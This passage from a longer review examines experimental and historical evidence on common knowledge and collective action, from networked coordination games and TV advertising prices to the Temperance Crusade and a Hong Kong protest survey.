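In one version, everyone joined as soon as Chwe's rule allowed it. In the other, people whom the rule allowed to join did so only with the probabilities observed in the silent cliques with global knowledge. The two versions gave nearly the same result, even though high-threshold participants in those cliques had joined only 62 to 79 per cent of the time.

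The reason is that people in these networks belong to several overlapping cliques, and the simulation gave them a separate chance to join with each one. If a person joins with probability 0.641 in any one clique, the probability that she joins with at least one of c cliques is

1 − (1 − 0.641)ᶜ.

This is 0.87 for two cliques and 0.95 for three. (The paper gives 0.902 for two, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) About half the people in the friendship network were in at least two cliques, and a quarter were in at least three. In the high school, nearly everyone was in more than one clique.

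Overlapping circles of friends probably give people more opportunities to join, but the simulation is likely to exaggerate the effect. It treats a person's decisions in different cliques as independent, whereas someone who is too nervous to march with her colleagues may also be too nervous to march with her cousins. It also lets people join even when too few others in their clique do. If four people all need each other and each joins with probability 0.641, all four join only 17 per cent of the time.

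The close match with Chwe's theory also resulted partly from the researchers' decision to apply the observed probabilities only to people whom the theory predicted would join. In the experiment, the largest departures from the theory came from participants who joined when it predicted that they wouldn't. A simulation that included this behavior would have produced much more participation, some of it by people whose thresholds were never met.

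### A second set of games

In *A Successive Analysis of Online Networked Common Knowledge Experiments*, He, Liu and colleagues examined 4,050 games played by 270 people. The paper probably dates from 2023 or later, because it acknowledges a National Science Foundation grant with a 2023 number. Its data appear to be separate from the 2018 experiment's, because participants played 15 rounds instead of 22 or 32, and successful joining paid 100 instead of 150. He, Liu and colleagues also refer to the 2018 paper as another study with similar data.

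The networks and thresholds were the same as before, and each participant again played with four bots. Staying out still paid 50, so the game now corresponds to z = 1, and a participant needed at least an even chance of success to join.

He and colleagues looked mainly at what they call the group payoff. They took five games with the same network and thresholds, each with a person in a different position, and added up the five people's earnings. For example, suppose the centre of a star and two of its points have low thresholds, and the other two points have high ones. The theory predicts that the three low-threshold players join and the other two stay out, for a total of 3 × 100 + 2 × 50 = 400. The five people never played with each other, so the group payoff measures how well individuals did against the bots rather than how well a group coordinated.

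Payoffs were higher in cliques than in circles and stars, and higher with messages than without. They were generally lower when more players had high thresholds. Whether participants had local or global knowledge made no significant difference overall.

The last result is surprising. If the bots followed the same rules as in 2018 and participants behaved as predicted, the group payoff in cliques would be 500 in every round with global knowledge but average only 350 with local knowledge. The payoffs in circles and stars would not differ, so the overall gap would be 50. He and colleagues say only that the bots followed Chwe's model. The bots may have acted the same way whether participants had local or global knowledge, so we can't tell from this result whether people understood what it meant to know the whole network.

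In silent cliques, group payoffs fell as the number of high-threshold players rose from none to two, three and four, but rose again, to about the level with three, when all five had high thresholds. With messages, payoffs hardly changed once at least two players had high thresholds. The paper calls the pattern in silent cliques a "phase change", which is a strong term for a reversal seen only at the last of five points.

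More participants stayed out when four players had high thresholds than when all five did, and more of those who joined did so when too few others did. He and colleagues don't explain why people chose this way. Perhaps players in identical positions expect each other to choose alike, while one player with a different threshold makes the others harder to predict.

The 2018 figures show no such dip. If we apply the rates from the silent cliques with global knowledge, an average of 3.9 of the five people join when three have high thresholds, 3.3 when four do and 3.2 when all five do. He and colleagues' statistical tests clearly support the dip, but the researchers ran them on the same data in which they had noticed it, and they treated the totals as independent although each person contributed to fifteen of them. It seems unwise to rely much on the dip until someone finds it in new data.

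### Wall posts and one-way links

The two experiments are not entirely independent, since Gizem Korkmaz worked on both. Virginia Tech's *New study targets effects of social media on collective action* (2018) announced a $2 million project, led by Korkmaz and funded by the US Department of Defense, to test models of this kind in laboratory, online and brain-imaging experiments.

Korkmaz also helped extend the theory to social media with one-way links, such as Twitter, where a person can follow someone who doesn't follow her back. In *Common Knowledge and Collective Action on Directed Communication Networks*, McDonald and Korkmaz assume that people post their thresholds and that their followers repost them.

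Suppose Ann follows Ben, Ben follows Cara and Cara follows Ann. Ann sees Ben's threshold in his post. She sees Cara's threshold when Ben reposts it, so she knows that Ben has seen it too. She also knows that Cara follows her and will repost her threshold, and that Ben will see the repost because he follows Cara. The same reasoning applies to Ben and Cara, so everyone knows all three thresholds and can work out that the others do too. Three one-way links are enough, whereas private messages that travel only one link would require six.

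This saving requires everyone to repost everything and read every repost. If Cara forgets to repost Ann's threshold, Ben never learns it, and Ann may not notice. McDonald and Korkmaz found that the conditions for common knowledge are less demanding for posts on Facebook walls, as in the model of Korkmaz and colleagues.

They also report an experiment with 120 people in five-player stars, circles and cliques, with the same low and high thresholds as the earlier experiments. All five players joined more often in sessions where they could write on each other's walls, and more often when the network met the theory's conditions for common knowledge. With global knowledge, participation was highest in cliques, then in stars, and lowest in circles.

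The theory doesn't fully explain this ranking. When everyone knows the network and can read their friends' walls, players in all three shapes can learn every threshold and know that the others have too, so all five should be able to join in any shape. The star may have done better than the circle because everyone in it can read one central wall, while people in a circle have to piece together the same information from several walls. McDonald and Korkmaz had not yet run experiments on Twitter-type networks, so the prediction that three people can coordinate through three one-way links remained untested.

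## Experiments on other group tasks in networks

Several research teams have varied the network in groups of real people, though not to test Chwe's theorem. Their participants usually know that everyone would like the group to succeed, so they have little of the doubt about others' willingness that kept people at home in Chwe's square network. Instead, they have to agree on one of several outcomes, pool what they know, or resist the temptation to let others do the work.

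A link can also mean different things in these experiments. It may let Ann receive Ben's messages, let her see what he chooses, or make her earnings depend on what he does. Many experiments combine two of these. In Chwe's model, links carry only messages, and Ann's payoff depends on the whole group. So even if a network's shape matters when links determine payoffs, who talks to whom may not matter.

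### Messages among four people

Choi and Lee (2009), in *Communication, Coordination and Networks*, studied a case close to Chwe's, in which links carry only messages and each player's earnings depend on everyone's choices. Four students each picked one of four actions, and they earned money only if all four picked the same one. Each action gave a different player three tokens and the others one each, so everyone wanted to agree but each preferred a different action. Before choosing, the players announced their intended actions to their neighbours in two or five rounds of non-binding messages.

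In the table, the centre is the player with three neighbours.

| Network | Links | Groups that agreed, 2 rounds | Groups that agreed, 5 rounds | Agreements on the centre's favourite, 2 rounds | Agreements on the centre's favourite, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique | 6 | 65% | 70% | – | – |
| Star | 3 | 64% | 73% | 76% | 45% |
| Kite | 4 | 56% | 68% | 56% | 34% |
| Line | 3 | 28% | 50% | – | – |

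Groups without messages agreed only 5 per cent of the time, so talking helped in every network. The clique, star and kite did not differ significantly, but the line did worse than all three, probably because its two ends are three links apart. With two rounds of messages, news can travel only two links before the players choose. Adding three more rounds helped the line significantly but not the other networks. The number of links can't explain the gap, because the star has no more links than the line.

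If messages travelled only one link and people insisted on certainty, four people who all needed each other could act only in a clique. The star probably did as well as the clique here because the central player could pass on what the others said, and because nobody had to worry that the others were unwilling.

The central player also earned more in the star than the others did. With two rounds of messages, central players kept to their first announcement through to the final choice in 91 per cent of games, and the others tended to give in. The agreement rates imply that the central player earned an average of 1.6 tokens per game and each of the others 0.7. With five rounds, the averages were 1.4 and 1.0, so the gains were more even when players had longer to talk.

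In the kite, two of the central player's neighbours can also talk to each other, which made them less likely to give in to the central player. When those two had just announced the same action and the central player a different one, each gave in less than 30 per cent of the time in the final choice. The outlying player, who hears only from the centre, gave in after 64 per cent of disagreements when there were two rounds of messages and 79 per cent when there were five. These rates come from small numbers of choices, but it makes sense that people resist a leader more easily when they can see someone else resisting too.

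Choi and Lee ran only one session, with 16 or 20 students, for each combination of network and number of rounds, and their tests treat repeated games among the same students as independent. The line network's disadvantage is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences among the other networks.

### Letters and chat among eight people

In *An experimental study on the effects of communication, credibility, and clustering*, links carry both messages and payoffs. Gary Charness, Francesco Feri and colleagues put people in groups of eight, with four neighbours each. People could message their neighbours for 90 seconds. They then each chose an action, and the computer paired each person with a random neighbour.

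Two players earned 100 each if both cooperated and 70 each if both played safe. But a player whose partner cooperated could earn 110 by not cooperating, leaving the partner with nothing. The game therefore involved free riding as well as coordination. A third action gave each player 90 if both chose it, and neither could gain by switching alone.

In the unclustered network, the eight people are split into two sets of four, and each person is linked to everyone in the other set and no one in their own. In the clustered network, each of a person's neighbours is linked to at least one of that person's other neighbours.

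Without messages, people cooperated about 9 per cent of the time in both networks. When they could send only a single letter indicating their intended action, they cooperated 13 per cent of the time in the clustered network and 15 per cent in the unclustered one. With free chat, these rates rose to 92.5 and 99.1 per cent respectively. The form of the messages mattered far more than the shape of the network. People who announced cooperation by letter cooperated only about a quarter of the time, while those who announced it in chat nearly always did.

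Letters worked much better after the researchers removed the cooperative action, which left an ordinary stag hunt. Without messages, players chose the safe action almost 90 per cent of the time, but with letters, 75 per cent of choices were the action needed for the better equilibrium. A single letter can apparently be enough when keeping a promise is in people's own interest as long as others believe it.

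With chat, all eight people cooperated in 96 per cent of games in the unclustered network and 67 per cent in the clustered one. The paper attributes the difference to how fast an appeal to cooperate spreads. When one person makes an appeal, her four neighbours hear it. In the unclustered network, any of them can reach all three remaining people by repeating it. In the clustered network, a repeated appeal reaches some people who have already heard it. This is a small-scale version of Granovetter's argument for weak ties.

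The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers had only four separate pools of 16 people for each network. They also conclude that clustering helps when people can't communicate, as earlier experiments had found. The 9 per cent cooperation rates in both networks give this conclusion little support.

### Watching neighbours choose

In other experiments, links let people see what their neighbours are choosing. McCubbins, Paturi and Weller (2009), in *Connected Coordination*, gave groups of 16 people three minutes to colour a network. Each person controlled one position, saw her neighbours' current colours and could switch between two colours as often as she liked. If every pair of neighbours ended up with different colours, each person earned at least a dollar. Otherwise nobody earned anything. The links therefore determined both whose choices each person could see and whose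 choices hers had to differ from.

Groups could coordinate in any network when both colours paid the same, but when one colour paid a bonus to whoever ended up with it, groups did better in networks with more links. The structure of the network seems to matter more when people disagree about how to coordinate.

Enemark, McCubbins and Weller (2014), in *Knowledge and networks*, used the same task and another in which all 16 people had to choose the same colour. They varied how much of the network each person could see. In the different-colours task, seeing the whole network saved significant time (an estimated 46 seconds or so) only on the circle, which had the fewest links.

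In the same-colour task, the estimates imply that seeing everything cut the time from about 16 seconds to 6 in a sparse random network, and from about 17 seconds to 5 in a segregated network where everyone had seven neighbours, so nobody stood out as a leader. It made no significant difference in the other three networks.

This full view gave people more than Chwe's global network knowledge, because it showed everyone's current colour as well as the links. Enemark and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. In the same-colour task, a person who sees all 16 colours can join the majority and doesn't need to know who is linked to whom.

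McCubbins and Weller (2019), in *Coordination, Communication, and Information*, also found that groups coordinated more easily when they had more links or knew more about the network's structure. Well-connected people helped only if others knew enough about the network to identify them. This makes sense if people choose among equally good outcomes by following the best-connected person, which works only when others pick out the same person.

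Extra links don't always help groups coordinate. In the different-colours task, a new link can also rule out some solutions, and Enemark and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment in which such links made coordination significantly harder.

### Finding the right answer together

Sometimes people have to work out which action is right as well as agree on it. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, tested this with groups of 10, 15 or 20 students, who had to discover whether the "world" was red or blue. At the start of each round, every student received a private signal, and exactly 60 per cent of the signals in each group were correct. The students then had 60 to 90 seconds, depending on group size, to choose a colour. They could change it as often as they liked and saw only their neighbours' current choices.

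The round ended as soon as everyone had chosen the correct colour, and each student earned 50 cents. If time ran out first, nobody earned anything. Students saw only the choices of those they were linked to, but their earnings depended on the whole group. Choosing the right colour alone carried no extra penalty, so the students did not face the danger that keeps people away from a small protest.

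The task would be easy if everyone could see the whole group, because students could begin with the colour of their signals and then join the majority. When people see only part of the group, the group can get stuck. Suppose 20 people each have three neighbours and belong to four clusters of five. Two neighbouring clusters choose red and the other two choose blue. Eight of the ten people who chose red see only red, and the other two see two reds and one blue. The same is true for those who chose blue, with the colours reversed. Nobody sees a majority for the other colour, so nobody has an obvious reason to switch.

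Brocas and Carrillo ran the experiment with 415 high school students and 265 students at the University of Southern California. They varied the number of neighbours and whether the wrong signals were scattered or concentrated in one or two small neighbourhoods. The table shows how often groups succeeded. The overall rate for groups of 20 is calculated from the paper's statistical estimates.

| Students and group size | All rounds | More neighbours, scattered wrong signals | Fewer neighbours, clustered wrong signals |
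|---|---|---|---|
| School, 10 | 26.0% | 36% | 13% |
| School, 15 | 21.3% | 23% | 21% |
| University, 10 | 82.3% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| University, 15 | 69.6% | 79% | 68% |
| University, 20 | About 21% | 45% | 5% |

Larger groups have a harder task because one person with the wrong colour makes everyone fail. University students did somewhat worse in groups of 15 than in groups of 10, and much worse in groups of 20. Among school students, the drop between groups of 10 and 15 was not significant.

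A student with fewer neighbours sees less of the evidence, and correct choices take longer to influence the whole group. Having fewer neighbours hurt school students significantly but not university students. The paper's estimates imply that, for school students in groups of ten with scattered wrong signals, it lowered the success rate in early rounds from about 32 to 22 per cent.

Clustering the wrong signals had a significant effect only on university students. In early rounds, it lowered the success rate from about 91 to 74 per cent in groups of ten whose members had more neighbours. When wrong signals are scattered, a student who has one probably sees several neighbours choosing the other colour and changes her mind. When they are clustered, most of her neighbours have the wrong signal too, and each sees the others' choices as confirmation.

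Clustering may have mattered less to school students because they relied less on their signals. Their first choice matched their signal 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.8 per cent for university students. If students were equally likely to follow right and wrong signals, first choices were correct about 53 per cent of the time for school students and about 58 per cent for university students. A school student therefore learned little from her neighbours' first choices.

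The two populations also responded differently when a group agreed on the wrong colour. The round then continued, which was a clue that something was wrong. In groups of ten, university students all chose the wrong colour and then moved away from it in 32.3 per cent of rounds, and stayed with it in 1.0 per cent. For school students, the figures were 18.4 and 8.2 per cent. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that university students suspected their own neighbourhood was wrong, while many school students assumed the mistake was elsewhere.

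The gap between the two student populations was 56 percentage points in groups of 10 and 48 in groups of 15. The easiest and hardest network conditions never differed by more than 40 points for the same population and group size. Only the increase from 10 to 20 members had an effect as large as the gap between populations. The two populations differed in age, education and background, and they played in different places, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. Brocas and Carrillo also had only five to seven university groups of each size.

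### Links that determine payoffs

When links determine payoffs, people play with their neighbours. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, had students play a stag hunt in two networks of 20 people with five neighbours each. One network was random, and the other consisted of four cliques of five, with each person also linked to someone in another clique. If two players both took the risk, they earned 5 each, and if both played safe, they earned 3 each. If only one took the risk, that player earned 1 and the other earned 4. After each period, players learned how many of their neighbours had made each choice.

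A person's best choice is to take the risk if more than two thirds of her neighbours do. A clique that settles on the safe choice should therefore stick with it, because each member has only one neighbour outside the clique. Simulations based on this rule predicted a clear difference between the networks, but Antonioni and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people took the risk.

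One reason is that at least 80 per cent of people took the risk in the first period, so few cliques had a chance to settle on the safe choice. People also responded to their neighbours more gradually than the rule assumes. Two of the eight groups in the clique network still fell into the trap, ending with some cliques taking the risk and others playing safe.

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, also found that network shape had no significant effect on average contributions to a public good. Groups of 24 people decided how much to contribute to a good they shared with their neighbours, in networks ranging from separate cliques to a random network. When the researchers added artificial players who always contributed everything, the benefit spread only to those players' direct neighbours. Players in this game can free ride,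 so the results are less informative about coordination than results from the stag hunt.

*Consensus, Cohesion and Connectivity* (2016) describes an experiment in which people met one partner per round and tried to settle on a shared convention. When partners came from a fixed grid or a fixed random network, no group reached a common convention in 30 rounds. When people could meet anyone in the group, every group did. Unlike in a stag hunt, where everyone can see which outcome is best, no option is obviously better for a convention such as a name, so different neighbourhoods can settle on different ones and block agreement across the group.

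Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, studied a game that resembles teamwork, in which each person chose an effort e from 0 to 100. If S is the total effort of her neighbours, she earned

20e − e²/2 + 0.1eS

points. Her effort is therefore more valuable when her neighbours work harder. On a circle of nine people, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 25. Everyone would earn more if all chose 33, but someone whose neighbours chose 33 would do best to choose about 27. The game has only one equilibrium, so it isn't a coordination game. People can do better than the equilibrium only by keeping up a norm of working harder than their own interest requires.

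The participants played 40 rounds, and the computer moved them to new positions in every round. The table compares their choices in the last ten rounds with the equilibrium and with the effort that would be best for the group.

| Network and position | Equilibrium | Best for the group | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 9 | 25 | 33 | 29 |
| Wheel of 9, centre | 44 | 100 | 51 |
| Wheel of 9, rim | 31 | 66 | 35 |
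| Network of 15, best-connected positions | 38 | 100 | 39 |
| Network of 15, other positions | 28 | 60 | 28–30 |

The norm held on the circle, weakened in the wheel and disappeared in the networks of 15 and 21. On a circle, everyone is in the same position, so equal effort is an obvious standard. In an irregular network, the best effort depends on a person's position, which makes it harder to agree on a standard or notice when someone falls short. People in the larger networks seemed to decide mainly by counting their own links.

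The number of people is unlikely to explain the difference, because nine people played in both the network of 15 and the circle. In the network of 15, some of their choices counted for two mirrored positions. The potential gains don't explain it either, since cooperation could raise the group's earnings by 108 per cent in the network of 15 but by only 7 per cent on the circle, where the norm was strongest. Even on the circle, the group earned no more than it would have in equilibrium, because people's efforts varied too much.

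### When the shape of the network matters

The table sets out what links do in the main experiments and how the network affected the outcome.

| Experiment | What a link carries | Whose choices affect a person's earnings | Effect of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Lee | Messages | Everyone's | Line much worse than the others |
| Charness, Feri and colleagues | Messages and payoffs | One random neighbour's | Clustering reduced cooperation with chat |
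| Enemark and colleagues, same colour | Current choices | Everyone's | A full view helped in two of five networks |
| Brocas and Carrillo | Current choices | Everyone's | Size, neighbours and clustered errors all mattered, but not to all students |
| Antonioni and colleagues | Payoffs and past choices | All neighbours' | None detected |
| Suri and Watts | Payoffs | All neighbours' | None detected |
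| Gallo and Yan | Payoffs and past choices | All neighbours' | Norm of extra effort only in simple networks |

The shape of a network seems to matter most when people can get the information they need only through their links, and when they have little time to get it. The line in Choi and Lee's experiment and the misinformed neighbourhoods in Brocas and Carrillo's fit this pattern. In Antonioni and colleagues' stag hunt, most people could guess from the start that others would take the risk, so they had little to learn from their neighbours.

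Small samples may also hide some effects. *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games* reviews experiments in which links determine payoffs and finds the evidence inconsistent. Two studies found that people in a circle network reached the better equilibrium less often than people in groups where everyone interacted. A third found no effect in networks of six, perhaps because experienced players coordinated so quickly that there was little difference to detect. Antonioni and colleagues ran only four sessions, so they could have missed a modest effect, but they would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in their simulations.

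None of these experiments shows a general advantage for tight groups, and clustering sometimes did harm. In Chwe's model, a tight group helps because each member knows that the others have also heard from enough willing people. Participants who already know that everyone wants to succeed don't need this reassurance, so the experiments are weak evidence against Chwe's claim.

These experiments are a better guide to how much a network's shape matters compared with other things. Replacing letters with chat raised cooperation by about 80 percentage points, while changing the network altered it by less than seven. Brocas and Carrillo's two populations differed by about 50 points in the same kinds of network. So if one experiment finds that people coordinate well on a star and another finds that different people coordinate badly on a circle, the difference may be due more to the participants than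 to the networks.

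## Evidence from advertising, recruitment and protest

These experiments used small groups, and a mistake usually cost someone a few dollars. Television advertisers spend far more, and they regularly choose between ways of reaching the same number of people. A firm can reach ten million households with one commercial on a popular programme, or with commercials on two smaller programmes that each attract a different five million. The two campaigns have the same reach, but viewers of the popular programme can guess that a great many other people are watching the commercial too. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe argued that this awareness is worth paying for when people want a product only if others have it.

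### What advertisers pay for a large audience

Chwe calls a product a social good if a person is more likely to buy it when more people do. A job-listing website is a clear example, because job seekers and employers each want to use the site that the other uses. Monster.com, one such site, advertised during two very different programmes with enormous audiences, the Super Bowl (the championship game of American football) and Barbara Walters's television interview with Monica Lewinsky.

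Between 1989 and 2000, 227 of the 550 Super Bowl commercials that Chwe counted were for beer, soft drinks or cars, while six were for batteries, motor oil or breakfast cereal. People drink beer together and notice what their neighbours drive, but few know which batteries their friends buy. This evidence is only suggestive, because many Super Bowl viewers are men, which might explain the beer and car commercials, though not those for soft drinks or credit cards.

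For a better test, Chwe used figures from Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, for 119 brands that advertised on the three main US networks in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. Chwe classed 18 brands as social, mostly because people tend to use them with others outside the household. These were 13 beers, Apple and IBM computers, Domino's Pizza, Gallo wine and the US Army. The other 101 brands were mostly household goods, such as cereal, bleach and deodorant.

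| | Social brands | Other brands |
|---|---|---|
| Number of brands | 18 | 101 |
| Average audience for a commercial, in households | 7.1 million | 5.6 million |
| Average price per thousand households | $10.20 | $5.40 |

Sellers of social goods, such as beer, bought commercials that reached larger audiences and paid nearly twice as much per household as sellers of other goods, such as deodorant.

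Common knowledge does not explain all of this gap. Advertisers pay extra to reach working women, middle-aged men and high-income households, and these people may be the ones who buy computers and beer. Sellers of social goods paid $4.29 more per thousand households before any adjustment. The premium fell to $1.17, or about 20 per cent, after Chwe adjusted for viewers' age, sex, income and region, and for the share of all households that each campaign reached in a month. These factors account for nearly three quarters of the original gap, but the rest is statistically significant.

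The adjustment for monthly reach matters because popular programmes might be expensive simply because they reach people who seldom watch television. Chwe found that monthly reach made no significant difference to the price per household once the other factors were included. Sellers of social goods also paid more than other advertisers at every level of reach. They seem to have valued large audiences for more than the number of people in them.

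Popular programmes could be valuable to advertisers for other reasons. Viewers may remember the commercials better, or take an expensive slot as a sign that the product is good. A network with one of the few hit programmes can also negotiate a higher price. Chwe replied that these explanations show why slots on popular programmes are expensive, but not why social brands are more willing to pay for them. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. A computer company may need to look reliable more than a bleach company does. Camera companies, which Chwe did not class as sellers of social goods, paid $10.70 per thousand households, more than the average social brand.

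Chwe also acknowledged that thirteen of the eighteen social brands were beers, so the result might be about beer drinkers rather than social goods. A product may also depend on publicity for reasons other than coordination among buyers. Master Lock advertised at the Super Bowl for twenty years in a row, once with a commercial showing a lock surviving a gunshot. The owner of a lock benefits if burglars have heard that it is tough, and doesn't care whether anyone else buys one.

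Chwe had no data on what viewers knew or bought, so the advertising prices show only what advertisers believed. They are good evidence that advertisers value a large simultaneous audience for more than its reach and demographics, but weaker evidence that common knowledge is the reason, because persuasion and prestige could also be worth more to the brands on Chwe's list.

### Recruits and their friends

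Protesters rarely have a mass broadcast like the Super Bowl, and many rely on people they know to learn who else is willing to take part. The sociologist Roger Gould, who studied the Paris Commune of 1871, described rebellion much as Chwe does. In Gould's account, people join only if they see themselves as part of a group that is large and united enough to have some chance of success. They learn whether it is through their social relations, which also let them recognise that others have recognised it too.

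The best-known evidence on which social ties matter comes from Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that took volunteers to Mississippi to register Black voters. According to Chwe's summary, people with a strong tie to another potential volunteer were much more likely to take part, while a weak tie made no difference. We would expect this if volunteers needed common knowledge, because a person's close friends tend to know each other.

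We would also expect this correlation between ties and participation if close friends are more persuasive, which was McAdam's own explanation. Friends may also have been similar before they met, so both might have gone to Mississippi even if they had never met. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Volunteers often belonged to religious or civil rights organisations, and when McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen took membership into account in a later analysis, the effect of a strong tie disappeared. They thought that the organisations gave people an identity as activists and support for acting on it. Chwe suggested instead that membership and strong ties both indicate that a person belongs to a group with common knowledge of its members' willingness to take part. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both an effect of strong ties and the disappearance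 of that effect would then support it.

Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern surveyed people about the demonstrations that brought down the East German government, and found that those with friends who took part were more likely to have taken part themselves. Chwe proposed a sharper test, which would also ask whether those friends knew each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each have three friends who are going to a demonstration, but only Ann's friends know one another. If people like Ann are more likely to go than people like Ben, the number of participating friends can't be the reason.

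This would rule out the simplest kinds of influence, but not all of them. If Ann stays home, her friends can discuss it among themselves and she will have to explain herself to the whole group, whereas Ben can give each friend a different excuse. Tight groups therefore produce more social pressure as well as more common knowledge.

### Railway accidents and the Temperance Crusade

Historical data sometimes allow researchers to rule out similarity between neighbours as an explanation, if something interrupted communication for reasons unrelated to the protest. *Information Networks and Collective Action* (García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim, 2022) uses railway accidents as such interruptions.

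One study examined the Temperance Crusade, in which almost 150,000 American women tried to close the saloons in their towns. The crusade began in Fredonia, New York, in December 1873 and had spread across 29 states by the following July. Women held meetings, delivered petitions to saloon owners and local officials, and marched to saloons, where they prayed, sang and held sit-ins. Hardly any of them could vote, so collective action was their only direct source of political power.

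Trains carried newspapers and visiting speakers from town to town, and newspapers used the telegraph to share stories. The table shows the share of towns in each position that held any crusade event.

| | No telegraph | Telegraph |
|---|---|---|
| No railway | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Railway | 6.4% | 8.0% |

Towns with railways might have protested more for other reasons, such as having more saloons. To address this, García-Jimeno and colleagues used a trade weekly to collect reports of 471 railway accidents during the crusade. They assumed that each accident cut the lines within 50 kilometres for seven days. An accident therefore changed which towns could hear from each other by rail that week, but had nothing to do with how the women in those towns felt about drink. They used these interruptions to estimate how much protests in one place affected the towns linked to it, separately from anything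 the towns had in common. Their results were similar when they changed the assumptions about how far an accident's effects extended.

When the crusade was spreading fastest, one more event in a neighbouring town linked by rail made a town six times as likely to hold its own event in the next ten days. The estimated effect of news by telegraph was even larger. Only one town in twenty ever held an event, so most towns did not protest even after a neighbour did.

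The two technologies also reinforced each other. In a separate comparison of towns close together, García-Jimeno and colleagues found that the chance of a new event in the two weeks after a neighbouring town's event was 10 percentage points higher in towns with both a rail link and a telegraph than in towns with only one. An incident in the memoirs of a crusade leader known as Mother Stewart suggests how this worked. Protesters in Bucyrus, Ohio, asked her to come and help. She telegraphed that she couldn't, a minister there telegraphed back that her absence would be disastrous, and an hour later she was on the train.

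This is strong evidence that news of one protest can cause another, but the news could have worked in several ways. Resistance to the crusade was local, so marchers in one town did nothing to protect marchers in the next, and the towns were not playing a single threshold game in which every participant counted toward the same total. News from elsewhere may have persuaded women that the cause was good, taught them how to run a sit-in or shown them that ordinary townswomen could do it. García-Jimeno and colleagues note that they can't fully separate learning from imitation, because they don't know which protests closed saloons.

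The news may also have created common knowledge within a town. Women read newspaper reports aloud at the meetings where they decided whether to protest, so each could see that the others had heard. But the data are only at the level of towns, so they can't show whether reports had more effect when read aloud at meetings than when read at home.

Common knowledge among the women of a town may not have been enough to start a march. The historian Jack Blocker, who compiled the records behind the study, thought that many towns held meetings but never marched because they were isolated from communication networks. Yet women at a church meeting should have been able to learn of each other's willingness without any news from outside. If Blocker was right, the outside news gave them something else they needed, perhaps confidence that a march could work.

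Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, studied the English Swing riots of 1830–31, a wave of unrest among farm workers. They found that information about the riots travelled through personal and trade networks but not through transport or mass media networks, and that local organisers helped the riots spread. Newspapers and railways, which were important in the Temperance Crusade, may therefore matter less where people hear of protests mainly from those they know and trade with. They also found that the information that spread the riots was not about repression. This counts against the simplest account of thresholds, in which news of a riot matters because it shows that the risk of arrest has fallen. As with Freedom Summer, personal contacts could have spread the riots through persuasion and pressure as easily as through common knowledge.

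### Why common knowledge is hard to isolate

The same problem is harder to solve for social media and mobile phones. Cantoni and colleagues review three relevant studies. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova found that the spread of an online social network increased protest turnout in Russia, and Manacorda and Tesei found that the spread of mobile phones increased it in Africa. González found that Chilean students were more likely to protest if their peers did.

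Cantoni and colleagues point out that each of these findings combines at least three effects. A person with a phone or an online account can learn when and where a protest will happen, how bad things are in the country and how many other people will turn out. Common knowledge would be a fourth effect and is even harder to observe. When someone posts the time of a march in a group chat, members learn the time, see who is interested and know that everyone else in the chat can see the same messages. If the march is then larger, we can't tell from turnout alone which of these drew more people.

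People also choose their online friends, so friends may behave alike because they were already alike. This was less of a problem for García-Jimeno and colleagues, because towns could not build new railways to like-minded neighbours during the few months of the crusade.

Researchers could help separate common knowledge from other effects of social connections by comparing actions that people take only if others join them with actions that people would take alone. If a well-connected group is more likely to take both kinds of action, its connections probably spread information or enthusiasm. If it is more likely to take only the first kind, common knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. Chwe uses this reasoning when he compares beer with bleach, because persuasive commercials should help to sell both.

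Chwe cites two other studies that compare public and private behaviour. Anna Harvey found that Americans were more likely to identify with a political party in states where voters could publicly register as its supporters. Juliet Schor found that women were more likely to choose an expensive brand of lipstick, which they may apply in front of others, than an expensive brand of facial cleanser, which they use at home. Both findings show that visibility matters, but both can be explained without coordination. For example, a woman who wants to impress people with an expensive lipstick may be happiest if nobody else owns one.

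A study that varies only how public a message is, as Arias did with the radio drama in Oaxaca, still can't rule out conversation and social pressure as explanations. A field study of protest would probably need to measure these too, for example by asking people what they thought others knew before the event and whether anyone had urged them to go.

### The Hong Kong experiment

In a test in Hong Kong, Cantoni and colleagues found that people were less willing to march when they expected others to, which contradicts the assumption behind everything so far.

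Opponents of the Chinese government's control over Hong Kong used to march every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. In 2003 about 500,000 people took part, and the Hong Kong government withdrew a proposed security law. Cantoni and colleagues studied the 2016 march by surveying students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology three times.

- On 24 June, students said whether they planned to march. They also guessed how many of the other students in the study planned to march and how many would actually do so. They earned a small bonus for accurate guesses.
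- On 30 June, the researchers told a randomly chosen two thirds of the students that 17 per cent of participants planned to march, and reminded them of their own guesses. All the students then guessed again how many would actually march.
- On 15 July, the students reported whether they had marched.

The analysis covers 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong and completed all three surveys. Their average guess about others' plans was close to the truth, but individual guesses varied widely, so the same information raised some students' expectations and lowered others'. The table shows the two groups separately, with numbers of marchers calculated from the paper's percentages.

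| Student's first guess | Effect of the information on expected turnout | Marched without the information | Marched with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | Down 9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more of their classmates planned to march were less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer did were more likely to go. In the threshold game, expecting a larger crowd never reduces a person's reason to join, so the game can't produce this result.

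The effect is large for a single sentence in an online survey. Of every 100 students who had guessed too high and would otherwise have stayed home, the sentence brought out about 6. Cantoni and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of voting, in which impersonal mailings brought out about 1 in 100 and visits to people's homes about 16. The information had the greatest effect on students whose guesses were furthest from the truth, which makes it more likely that the change in expectations caused the effect.

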